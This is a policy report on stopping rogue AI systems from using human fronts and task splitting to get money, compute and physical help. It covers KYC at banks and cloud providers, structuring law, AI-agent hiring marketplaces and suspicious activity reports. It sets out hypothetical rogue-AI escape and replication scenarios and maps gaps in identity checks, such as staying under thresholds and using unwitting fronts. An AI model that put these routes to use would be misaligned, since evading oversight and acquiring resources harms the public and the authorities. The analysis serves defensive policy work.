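Platforms could require requesters to state a purpose for each task. On its own this is a weak check, because lying is easy and an AI system can write a plausible purpose for every task. The women in Kuala Lumpur said they had been given a false purpose. Isak and Dressman similarly argue that AI monitors should track what users have actually obtained, which is safer than relying on what users say they want, because users can easily make their stated aims sound harmless.

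A stated purpose is more useful if it is specific enough to check. A television company that films pranks in an airport should have a name, an office and the airport's permission, so one phone call could have tested the story. Stated purposes can also reveal contradictions once someone has linked the tasks. If one requester has described the same address as a film set, a warehouse and a relative's home, that is a much better reason to investigate than any of the tasks alone.

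The statement's effect on workers depends on what they already suspect. Unwitting helpers can check it and perhaps show it to the police later. It gives wilfully blind helpers an excuse, much as the line "It is completely legal" did in the Dutch recruitment ads. Helpers who know what they are part of would learn nothing from it and might help to write it.

### Controlling the few things a project cannot do without

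Some projects depend on an item that few people have a good reason to buy. A seller who checks every buyer of that item can stop the project without knowing anything about the other tasks. Many countries already require a licence to buy explosives. If the seller caught half of the improper orders, the check would be more effective than relying on 20 workers, when the chance that at least one of them becomes suspicious is 33 per cent. It would also apply to every kind of helper, including committed ones who would never report anything.

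Many harmful projects need nothing unusual. No sensible list of controlled goods would include the car parts and GPS trackers in the Stuttgart parcels, and people can start a fire with things from any supermarket. VX, by contrast, is classed as a weapon of mass destruction and no shop sells it, but whoever planned the attack in Kuala Lumpur still obtained it. Strict control is likely to work better against a requester who has to buy from ordinary suppliers than against a state that can make what it needs.

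A rogue AI would usually have to buy what it needs, at least at first. Large amounts of advanced computing power and made-to-order DNA are plausible candidates for strict control, because relatively few companies supply them and most customers can explain why they want them. The list of controlled goods would have to be short enough that the checks don't obstruct ordinary business, and it would have to include the right items in advance. Isak and Dressman's monitor has the same weakness, since it can recognise only attacks whose components experts have already written down. A helper authorised to place such orders at work could also get past a check on the buyer.

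### Making splitting itself a crime

US law already punishes one kind of splitting. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and someone who wants to avoid a report might deposit $27,000 in three instalments of $9,000. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, makes it an offence to structure a transaction, or help someone else do so, to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

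Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, but they don't have to prove that the money came from crime. This makes the law attractive as a model for task splitting, because the authorities could act on the pattern before they understood the project. However, the US tax agency (the IRS) ran a forfeiture programme under this law that was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of its seizures were from businesses with lawful income. TIGTA, the inspectorate that audits the IRS, examined a sample of structuring investigations and could identify the source of the money in 278 of them. In 91 per cent of those, the money was legal. The IRS often used civil forfeiture, which does not require a conviction, and TIGTA cites press reports that owners had to prove their innocence and that many gave up.

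Under a policy adopted in October 2014, the IRS no longer seizes money in cases that involve only structuring of legal funds, unless there are exceptional circumstances. The pattern of deposits had been easy to find, but it was a poor indicator of who was dangerous.

A law against splitting tasks would probably work less well than the law against splitting cash deposits, because gig work has no equivalent of the $10,000 threshold. Builders, film crews and wedding planners also divide projects among people who know only their own part, usually to save time. If an AI system did the splitting, the law would miss the main culprit, since a court cannot convict an AI. Unwitting helpers would lack the purpose that the offence requires. The law would therefore reach only people who knowingly organise others, as Reeves did in London, and prosecutors could already charge him with arson.

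The structuring model fits better where a strict control already exists. If buying more than a set quantity of a certain chemical required a licence, the law could make it a crime to recruit several people to buy smaller amounts to avoid needing one. The quantity limit would serve as a threshold, as there is with cash, and would give sellers a reason to compare their orders. A person who bought one small amount without knowing about the other purchases would still commit no offence, but could help investigators find the organiser.

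## Can identity checks on payments and cloud computing stop an AI from using human fronts?

A rogue AI has to run on somebody's computers. Unless it breaks into them, it has to pay, which usually requires an account in the name of a person or company. Banks run know-your-customer (KYC) checks before opening one, and some researchers and US officials want companies that rent out computing power to do the same. These checks are good at rejecting invented identities, but a human front is a real person who may have a clean record.

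Suppose a rogue AI poses as a businessman called Daniel Weiss and emails Tom, a web designer in Leeds who is short of work. It hires him to set up a company called Larkfield Data, open a bank account for it and rent some servers. Tom thinks he is helping a foreign client move into the British market.

### How a bank checks a customer

The bank first asks Tom for his name, date of birth, home address and passport number, along with the company's registration number, address and the names of its directors. It then verifies these details. Typically, its software checks a photo of the passport for signs of forgery and compares the face with a selfie or short video, and its staff look up the company in the official register.

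The bank then identifies the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company. Under the US definition, this is any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 per cent of it (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). The bank also compares the names of owners and directors with sanctions lists of the people and organisations it must not deal with.

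The bank also scores the customer's risk. A web designer with customers in Leeds would score low. A new company with an owner abroad and plans for large transfers would score higher, and the bank would ask more questions, such as where the money comes from. After the account opens, the bank monitors whether the payments fit what Tom told it. If he described a business that builds websites for local shops, and the business then spends £20,000 a month on servers, the bank may ask why and may report him if the answer makes no sense.

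### What the bank learns about a front

A check like this can establish whether Tom exists, whether he controls the account, and whom he is acting for. His passport shows that he exists. The selfie, and later the codes the bank sends to his phone, are good evidence that he controls the account until he gives someone else the login. Tom passes the first two tests, and he would pass them just as easily if he knew whom he was working for.

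The bank depends largely on Tom to tell it whom he is acting for. He thinks the arrangement is honest, so he may well answer that the company belongs to Daniel Weiss. The bank will then ask for Weiss's passport, and the AI will have to produce a convincing forgery or drop the plan. The question therefore works best on people who think they have nothing to hide, since a front who knows the arrangement is dishonest can leave Weiss out.

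Tom might not even have to lie. The US definition of a beneficial owner covers only individuals, and an AI system is not one. If Tom owns all the shares, he is the beneficial owner, even if he knows that an AI makes every decision. Banks could close this gap by asking whether any person or AI system gives the customer instructions. A committed helper would answer no, but investigators would then have his signed false statement.

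Official registers of company owners are of limited help. In January 2024 the US Treasury began requiring companies to report their beneficial owners, because criminals were hiding money behind shell companies. In March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a complete register would list Tom as the owner of Larkfield Data if he had put his name on the forms.

Stricter document checks can also increase the demand for fronts. An AI system that can open an account with an invented name and a forged passport has little reason to recruit anyone. Once banks reliably detect forgeries, it needs a real person or an account that a real person already has. Gig platforms have the same problem with workers who rent out their accounts. Most of the mule accounts in Westmore and Owen's study were not new, so many of the holders had probably passed the identity check at opening long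 before anyone recruited them, and only later monitoring could catch them.

### Where payments meet an identity check

Some payments, such as those in stablecoins, can be made without a bank account, and identity checks vary. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to exchange them for ordinary money at a fixed rate, usually one dollar per coin.

| | Who checks whom | What they may not know |
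|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The bank checks the account holder and, for a company, its owners | Who gives the account holder instructions |
| Card payment | The cardholder's bank checks the cardholder, and the shop's payment firm checks the shop | Who typed in the card number |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | The exchange checks customers who swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency or back | Who controls the coins after they leave the exchange |
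| Stablecoin | The issuer checks customers who buy coins from it or redeem them | Who holds the coins in between |

Card networks such as Visa leave the checks on individual cardholders to the banks that issue the cards, so getting a card is only as hard as getting the account behind it. A user who gives an AI agent his card number does what a front would do, because the agent can then pay through an account that has already passed the bank's checks.

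Cryptocurrency is the weakest point in these checks because anyone can create a wallet (a program that holds the secret keys to some coins) without showing identification, and whoever has the keys can spend the coins. Qu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that AI systems would rely on wallets because they have no legal identity to show a bank. An AI with coins could then pay for cloud servers or access to AI models without a human front, if the seller accepts cryptocurrency.

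An AI would still need a way to get the coins. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite MiniMax, an AI company that reports running costs of about a dollar an hour for one of its models, or $168 a week. On these self-reported figures, an agent might just cover its running costs. But the $200 came through a publishing platform, and platforms usually pay a named account holder. An AI that earns ordinary money needs someone to receive it, and probably someone to pass an exchange's identity check and convert it into coins.

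Stablecoins give the authorities more options than most cryptocurrencies because the issuer can usually freeze the coins in a particular wallet. The GENIUS Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order, and to run anti-money-laundering checks much as banks do. The Act takes effect in January 2027 at the latest. Freezing coins would work as well against an AI as against a person, but someone would first have to find the wallet.

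### Payments by AI agents

Ordinary businesses also want AI agents to make payments, and technology companies have built systems for this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user has allowed in a document the user signs digitally, which leaves evidence of who gave permission. Another system, x402, lets a program pay a website in stablecoins directly from a wallet without opening an account, so the payment may show only which wallet paid.

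Payments by AI agents have been small. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), Agent.market, a platform for AI agents, reported 165 million transactions worth a total of $50 million in April 2026. If those figures are right, the average payment was about 30 cents. An identity check on every purchase would cost far more than that, so any check has to happen once, when somebody registers the agent or funds its wallet.

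Official work on tying agents to verified people is at an early stage. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) reports that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites, has concluded that adapting existing systems will not be enough for AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026) lists two US efforts that began in February 2026: a concept paper on agent identity from the standards agency NIST, and an agent standards initiative at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Concept papers describe work an agency might do and are not binding.

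Some security companies now sell software that registers each AI agent and gives it permission for a single task, and others are developing ways to prove which person an agent works for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) points out that a shop dealing with such an agent learns which agent it is and what it has technical access to, but that contracts still have to settle what the agent may agree to and who bears the loss if it oversteps.

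Suppose every shop and cloud company refused to deal with agents that had no verified person behind them. A rogue AI would have to pass as a human customer or get someone to register it. Tom could register it as easily as he opened the bank account. But his name would be attached to everything the AI bought, and cancelling one registration would stop all its purchases at once. Each front would therefore be more useful to investigators, and the AI would have to replace Tom before it could buy anything else.

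Registration would do much less to stop an agent that misuses its own user's card. Hannah Fry's team gave the agent Cass a payment card, so an identity check would have found a real cardholder who had agreed to the arrangement. Limits on what the agent may buy are more useful here. An agent permitted to spend only £5, and only on paperclips, cannot use the card to rent a server.

### Identity checks for cloud computing

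Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train one of the most advanced AI models. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. The cloud company would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, check them against official registers and ask what the customer planned to use the computing power for. It would then watch for signs that the customer was using it for something else.

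Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses each chip, because they charge by the hour. Egan and Heim propose using these records to trigger warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and to cut off any customer who reaches it without passing the check. The company would not have to look at the customer's data, which protects privacy but makes it hard to discover that a customer has lied about their purpose. Some cloud services also encrypt the work so that even the company that owns the computers cannot read it.

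Some of the proposal's warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain where its money comes from, would fit a rogue AI. In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to get more computing power. They want cloud companies to prevent this by checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Larkfield Data would pass this check because it is one.

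The threshold is a bigger problem. Egan and Heim chose it to catch people who train new models, and they left the computing power needed to run a finished model for later work. A rogue AI has already been trained and may only need computing power to keep running. A very large model whose files fill 5 terabytes would need at least eight servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, or 64 chips. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, one copy would cost about $1.4 million a year, so it could run for more than 35 years before the bill reached $50 million. Smaller models would need far less computing power.

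Egan and Heim also suggested a lighter check for all cloud customers and the full check for only the largest. Rogue AI systems would mostly encounter the lighter check, which would reject invented customers but probably accept Tom.

The US government had already begun planning something like that lighter check. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and the department published its proposal in January 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024). Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make the same checks. Cloud companies would also have to tell the government when foreigners used their computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

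The proposal covered Tom because he is British, but an American front could have rented the same servers without any check under these rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024), the reporting duty for AI training came from an order President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as unfinished in March 2025. The rule's status since then is unclear.

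A newer US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, gives some data centres a reason to find out who owns their customers. It is meant to stop companies in China and certain other countries from using data centres abroad to get around limits on chip exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

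Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide these companies with large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at about 760 H100 chips, enough to run 11 copies of the 5-terabyte model. But the threshold would rarely matter for a rogue AI, because the rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Larkfield Data has its headquarters in Leeds and no parent company, so it could rent any number of chips without triggering the rule.

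Rules may also have little effect until regulators enforce them. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Cloud companies have their own reason to check large customers, since they want to be sure of getting paid, but that reason is weaker when a customer pays in advance.

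### Is computing power easy or hard to keep from a rogue AI?

In November 2024 METR, the group behind the TaskRabbit test, published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which AI systems escape control, earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this on a large scale. It thought AI systems could probably get past basic identity checks by using shell companies, or avoid them by buying computer chips made for gaming from shops. It also thought capable systems could hide most of their computers from the authorities.

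Other safety researchers think an AI's purchases of computing power would be relatively easy to block. They accept that fraud is hard to stop, but the proceeds still have to reach someone who sells or rents out suitable chips, and there are far fewer of those sellers than potential fraud victims. An AI that runs thousands of copies also leaves more traces than one that runs ten. And governments worried enough to slow down AI development as a whole would presumably be willing to make cloud companies check their customers.

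One objection to identity checks is that suitable chips are already all over the world. In 2024, customers could rent several eight-chip servers without an identity check, and a rogue AI could move to countries with laxer rules if the main suppliers became stricter. Qu and colleagues also expect central control to make self-funding AI systems rarer but not to prevent them.

Much of this disagreement is about quantity. Even people who think a rogue AI would be hard to eliminate tend to accept that governments could keep it from getting close to the computing power of a large AI company. That limit would help a lot if the danger grows with the number of copies, but much less if a few copies could do serious damage, for example by breaking into critical computer systems.

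According to Qu and colleagues, a rogue AI survives if it starts new copies faster than people shut them down. Identity checks can affect both rates. Suppose the AI runs on 100 rented accounts, and cloud companies find and close 10 per cent of them each month. It needs ten new accounts a month to stay the same size. Opening them may take minutes if each requires only an email address, but if each requires a different person with a verified identity, the AI has to recruit ten fronts a month.

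If one person in 100 agrees, as in the earlier example, the AI has to approach about 1,000 people a month to recruit ten. If one in 100 reports the approach, the authorities get about ten reports. If cloud companies closed 30 per cent of the accounts each month, the AI would have to approach about 3,000 people to recruit 30, and the authorities would get about 30 reports. A check can therefore be useful even if every front passes it, provided that it limits how many accounts one person can open and helps cloud companies find the AI's other accounts. This benefit disappears if a few sellers skip the check, because the AI will rent from them.

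The first results from RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, showed in April 2025 that models struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their own. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has newer results, but no separate score for identity checks. On 11 simplified RepliBench tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power and had more trouble staying on the computers they had obtained.

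Those results are more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since. Real companies may also be stricter or laxer than the simplified tests. If models learn to pass identity checks with forged documents, fronts will become less necessary, and measures aimed at fronts will matter less until the checks improve.

### What the checks do to each kind of helper

A check can stop unwitting helpers altogether if the bank or cloud company asks who is behind the purchase and verifies the answer. Tom would have named Weiss, and a video call with Weiss's supposed accountant would not substitute for a valid passport. If the company asks only who Tom is, he gets his servers and the check only leaves a record. Asking who is behind a purchase places little burden on honest customers, at least compared with stricter document checks, which shut out people who have no papers.

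The same question makes it harder for wilfully blind helpers to avoid thinking about the arrangement. A student who rents out his bank account can ignore his statements, but he cannot open a company account without writing down who owns the company. Some people will drop out at that point, and others will write down whatever the recruiter suggests. Nobody seems to have measured how many people are in each group. The record may still deter some of them, because they know the police would come to them first.

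Sympathetic helpers can often pass identity checks without lying. A man who wants to rent a server for his companion chatbot is a real customer with his own card, and he intends to run a chatbot. A check could help most by slowing him down. If the cloud company made new customers wait three days for its most powerful chips, his sister would have more time to call and try to talk him out of it. The wait would annoy many legitimate customers, so it makes more sense for large first orders than for every account.

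Committed helpers will pass most identity checks, lying when they have to. Checking them mainly creates a record, which investigators can use to trace the servers and shut down the copies of the AI that the helpers pay for. Cloud companies can also use the record to refuse the same person next time. These checks don't stop an engineer from copying a model out of her employer's data centre, though they can help once someone has to rent servers to run it.

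## Can gig platforms check who is hiring?

Banks and cloud companies check the customers who pay them, but gig platforms mostly check the workers. A platform asks a cleaner for identity documents because she works in customers' homes, and because it has to pay her and may have to report her earnings to the tax office. A customer often needs only a working payment card. In ARC Evals' 2023 test, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker under a fake name that the researchers had supplied.

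These checks screen the worker rather than the requester, so when a misaligned AI system does the hiring, the platform knows a good deal about the person it hires and very little about the system itself.

### How an AI agent hires someone on RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. It opened on 1 February 2026, and about 590,000 people had signed up by March, according to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) puts the number at 776,000 in July. By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had nearly stopped. Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, lists a team of three in its online profile, *RentAHuman*.

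The site has had far more workers than work. Becher reports about 11,300 open tasks in March and about 5,500 completed jobs. A Wired reporter got no work even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour, and he found that human founders were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents. One early task offered $100 to hold up a sign in public saying that an AI had paid for it. The company has since used the site to collect training data for robots and to run a laundromat managed by an AI.

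An AI agent uses RentAHuman through a connector, software that lets it search for workers, post tasks and accept applicants without opening a web page. According to RentAHuman's May 2026 instructions for the connector, an agent can register by itself with a name and an email address. It can instead ask for a pairing code, which a human operator enters on the site to link the agent to their account, but this is optional. A single task can have up to 500 workers.

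Each agent also gets a cryptographic key, which stops others from posting under its identity. The key can show that two tasks came from the same agent, but not who runs that agent, and the agent can create another identity at any time.

Payment is the closest thing to an identity check on the requester. When the platform launched, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that workers received stablecoins. By May, requesters with ordinary accounts had to pay by card before the work began. A bank has presumably checked the cardholder's identity, but the agent may be using the card without the cardholder's knowledge.

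RentAHuman was stricter with at least one worker. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST article signed up from Iran to see the site as a worker would. During registration he learned that paid tasks were not available in his country.

### The study of 303 task listings

The best evidence about these requesters comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, in which Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar collected all 303 task listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Requesters had posted 204 of them through the website and the other 99 through software connected directly to the marketplace. Workers had no reliable way to tell which requesters used software, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 as human, including all 99 that did.

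Two researchers independently looked for listings that could help an attacker, and sorted them into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open new email accounts for someone else |
| Posing as another person | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under someone else's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
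| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for 500 people |
| Getting around login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median pay across all the listings was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Four of the six classes had a lower median, although the study's summary presents $25 as the price of abuse.

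Some tasks in the reconnaissance class were harmless in themselves, such as photographing a glacier and the calls to the library. Mehta and Deshkumar count them because an attacker could use the same method on a more sensitive target. A more alarming listing in this class was for workers to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

Several requesters were probably programs. One account posted 20 listings under three names, a median of 28 seconds apart. Other listings included instructions to send results to an internet address that works only on the requester's own computer, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make. An agent called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, gave detailed measurements and wrote "I need a body." A person may well have told the agent to post the listing, which received 31 applications.

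Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules to catch signs of abuse such as requests to open accounts, contact outside the site, and many openings at very low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, and Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 as abusive and one as a false positive. RentAHuman seemed to have no such screening at the time. Listings that asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up until they ended.

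These results probably make screening look easier than it is. Mehta and Deshkumar already knew which listings were abusive when they wrote the rules, and they tested the rules on the same listings. The requesters also had little reason to hide what they wanted. The rules might do much worse on new listings, especially once requesters learn to reword their requests.

The study covers one site for two weeks, and 57 per cent of the listings date from the first five days. Its count of programmatic listings is also only a rough guide to how many came from AI, because a person can post through software and an AI agent that operates a web browser would look like a human visitor.

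Some of the totals conflict. The study gives 50,953 applications in one place and 29,953 in another. The six classes of abuse add up to 35 cases, but the rules supposedly caught 51. If only 35 listings were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags, about a third, were wrong.

Whichever total is right, the rules are better at detecting crude fraud than a careful AI system. For example, a request to collect a parcel and leave it at another address would not trigger any of them.

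### Verifying requesters

A platform could ask requesters for the same documents it asks workers for. Outlier, a company that pays people to help train AI models, already checks its workers' identity documents, phone numbers and tax details. But it pays much more for work done in Europe or the US than in poorer countries, so workers in those countries want accounts registered in Europe or the US.

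AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in these accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. The reporters posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan phone number, offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He made his internet connection look Spanish and began the registration. He needed Bartolome only to pass on a code from his phone and upload his photo ID. The reporters stopped at that point. Other account owners rent theirs out for a share of the wages. One worker said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half the wages.

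Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day, but account sellers have good reason to exaggerate. Another seller took $100 from the reporters, demanded $50 more and never delivered the account.

Monitoring after registration seems to have caused the traders more trouble than the identity check. A man who said he ran a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he couldn't work out. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it checks documents and also looks for suspicious behaviour.

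If platforms verified requesters, a similar trade in requester accounts would probably develop. It might even be easier to run, because someone who rents a worker's account has to keep doing good work on it, while someone who rents a requester's account only has to pay and can use it to hire hundreds of people. Verification would therefore work better if new requesters could hire only a few people at first. A platform could also look for unusual behaviour, although 20 listings at 28-second intervals would stand out much more on TaskRabbit than on a site built for AI agents.

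The people who rent out such accounts are likely to be wilfully blind helpers, since they know that a stranger is using their name.

### Naming a responsible person for each agent

RentAHuman could make its pairing code compulsory, so that every agent had a named operator. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, already makes users responsible for any automated tool they use on the site under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, though this is not a precedent for checking who operates the tool.

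This control would be most useful when the operator is honest and the agent is misbehaving. In the RentAHuman study, an account called Cursor Agent, apparently a programmer's AI assistant, posted seven listings for software and design work. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a developer might not know an assistant was hiring people. If the platform emailed the developer before each hire, the developer could stop it.

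A rival marketplace, GetterDone, requires the user to confirm every paid action in the conversation with the agent. It also enforces spending limits on its own servers, where the agent can't change them. The confirmation is the weaker protection because a misaligned agent could misdescribe the task to the user. A message sent directly from the platform to the user would be harder to distort.

A rogue AI has no honest operator to warn, so it would need someone to pose as one. North Korean IT workers have had a similar problem for years. They take remote jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities, and the employer mails a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. An American there connects the laptop to the internet and installs software that lets the North Korean control it from abroad.

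Matthew Knoot hosted laptops like this in Nashville for about a year. The North Koreans paid him $15,100, roughly 6 per cent of what the companies paid for the work, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Erick Prince, who took part in a separate scheme for about four years and earned $89,000, received the same sentence a few days later. Larger operators have received longer sentences, including nine years for one of two men from New Jersey, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two US citizens get combined 16 years in prison*.

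The employers had a name, an address and a real person at that address, but they still did not know who was doing the work. A gig platform with a named operator for every agent could be in the same position. The operator's other activities would also be harder to find, because a false operator might only have to enter a code once, whereas a laptop host has to keep the equipment at home, where the police can search for it. But the platform could suspend all of the agent's tasks at once.

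As with bank accounts, stricter checks can increase demand for fronts. North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, and provide fingerprints or urine samples, according to an FBI notice described in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). An AI system could do the same, although each task would cost it money and give someone another chance to become suspicious.

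A sympathetic helper, such as the man with the companion chatbot, could truthfully register as the chatbot's operator. The platform would have no reason to refuse him, but it would know whom to contact if the chatbot began hiring people for something odd.

### Labelling tasks posted by AI

RentAHuman's servers already record whether a task came through the website or from software. The site could show this to workers without relying on requesters to describe themselves. The label should read "posted by software", since that is all the records show.

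An AI system could avoid the label by using the website through a browser. Workers might then assume that unlabelled tasks come from humans, which would make the AI's cover story more convincing. A platform could reduce this risk by telling workers that an unlabelled task may still come from an AI.

A label showing that an AI agent is hiring would probably deter few workers on RentAHuman, where people sign up specifically to work for AI agents. It would be more informative on a general platform, where workers who see it might ask who runs the agent. Workers who sympathize with AIs might also use the label to seek out these tasks.

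### Holding payment in escrow

With escrow, the platform holds the payment until the requester approves the work. On RentAHuman, the requester can dispute poor work, and the money then stays frozen until an administrator reviews the case. If the requester does nothing, the worker eventually gets paid automatically.

This protects requesters and workers from each other but does little for anyone else, because the courier has delivered the parcel by the time the platform freezes the money.

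Escrow doesn't always protect workers. A researcher on the RentAHuman study applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot with his application, but the requester never accepted the application or paid him. Of the 37 listings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 showed no worker as hired. Some requesters may have collected free work, while others may have closed tasks they no longer wanted.

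An AI system that got its work done at the application stage would avoid the only identity check, which is the card payment. The platform could prevent this by requiring a deposit before it published a task, so that somebody's card was on record before the AI could contact any workers. A short delay before the task went live would also give the cardholder time to notice the charge.

### Restricting risky tasks

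Some tasks need closer review, whoever posts them. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that a person should approve any task that exceeds set limits on price or number of workers, or that falls into a risky category. For misaligned AI systems, sensible categories would include opening accounts, passing identity checks for someone else, setting up companies and hosting computer equipment, because honest requesters rarely need a stranger to do these things.

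Greig reports that North Korean recruiters have offered laptop hosting to low-income Americans as an ordinary freelance job. A platform that reviewed every request to keep a stranger's computer at home could have asked why the owner couldn't keep it. The same review would apply to an AI system's request to run a server in someone's home.

Restrictions can occasionally catch a project split into smaller tasks. The JURIST article describes a stalker whose AI agent hires one worker to note when a person leaves a building, another to photograph an address the person visits, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. A rule against tracking private individuals could catch the first request even if nobody connected the three. The other two might still pass as routine property checks.

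Reviewing a few categories of task need not be expensive. If a platform receives 10,000 tasks a month and 2 per cent need review, the 200 reviews would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each, or roughly a week of one employee's time. But a false description can fool a reviewer who sees nothing else, so workers would have to report tasks that didn't match their descriptions.

### Would abuse move to other platforms?

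Marketplaces with looser rules already exist. On Human Pages, agents get access automatically when they register, and proof of who is behind them is optional, according to Glama's *mcp-humanpages*. RentHuman, which offers Russian-speaking workers, takes payment in a stablecoin, so its requesters may not need a card.

Older markets also give reason to expect abuse to move elsewhere. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from more than a decade ago finding that about 30 per cent of jobs on the general site Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk, and other work showing that anonymous online markets tend to reappear after the police close them. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected only a short-lived disruption after US investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices in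 September 2026.

Requesters can move remote tasks to another platform more easily than physical errands. In the RentAHuman study, 92 per cent of listings allowed people to work remotely, and a requester could offer those jobs on almost any site. Physical errands need someone nearby. If a large platform has 40 workers in a city and each has a one in ten chance of accepting a task, the chance that at least one accepts is over 98 per cent. If a small platform has two workers there, the chance is 19 per cent. Controls on the largest platforms could therefore make physical help harder to find even if every smaller platform ignored them.

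Companies that serve many platforms could further limit displacement. A payment company like Stripe could refuse to process payments for marketplaces that do not verify requesters, though this would not affect sites that take only cryptocurrency. AI developers could also make their agents ask for human approval before using any hiring site, and Mehta and Deshkumar suggest building such a rule into the connectors for risky categories of task. This would help with an agent still under its developer's or operator's control, but a rogue AI on its own rented servers could use a connector without the rule.

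## Would reports of suspicious activity reveal work directed by an AI?

Banks must report customers they suspect of crime, and they file millions of these reports a year. Gig platforms, cloud companies and AI companies have no comparable duty to report work that a misaligned AI system may have ordered. If they had one, investigators could combine clues that mean little to any one company, but they might also receive far more false alarms than they could check.

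### What happens after a bank becomes suspicious

Suppose Larkfield Data, the company Tom set up without knowing his client was an AI, spends far more on servers than his bank expected, and the bank's software flags the account. An employee reviews it and may ask Tom to explain the spending.

If she still suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR). British banks file with the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency. The unit sorts the reports and passes them on, as AAT Comment explains. American banks file with FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury.

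The US added suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 1996 because criminals could easily stay under the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that the authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not work out what to avoid.

A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the UKFIU for consent before making it. The answer takes 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Tom could not successfully sue the bank for reporting him in good faith. Bank staff who told him about the report could be committing a crime, because a warning might give him time to move the money.

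Most reports then sit in a database until an investigator searches for a name. In the US, 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database directly.

The employee may never report Tom's case. If the AI earned its money lawfully, using it to pay for servers is not money laundering, so the employee could find the account very strange and still have no crime to report.

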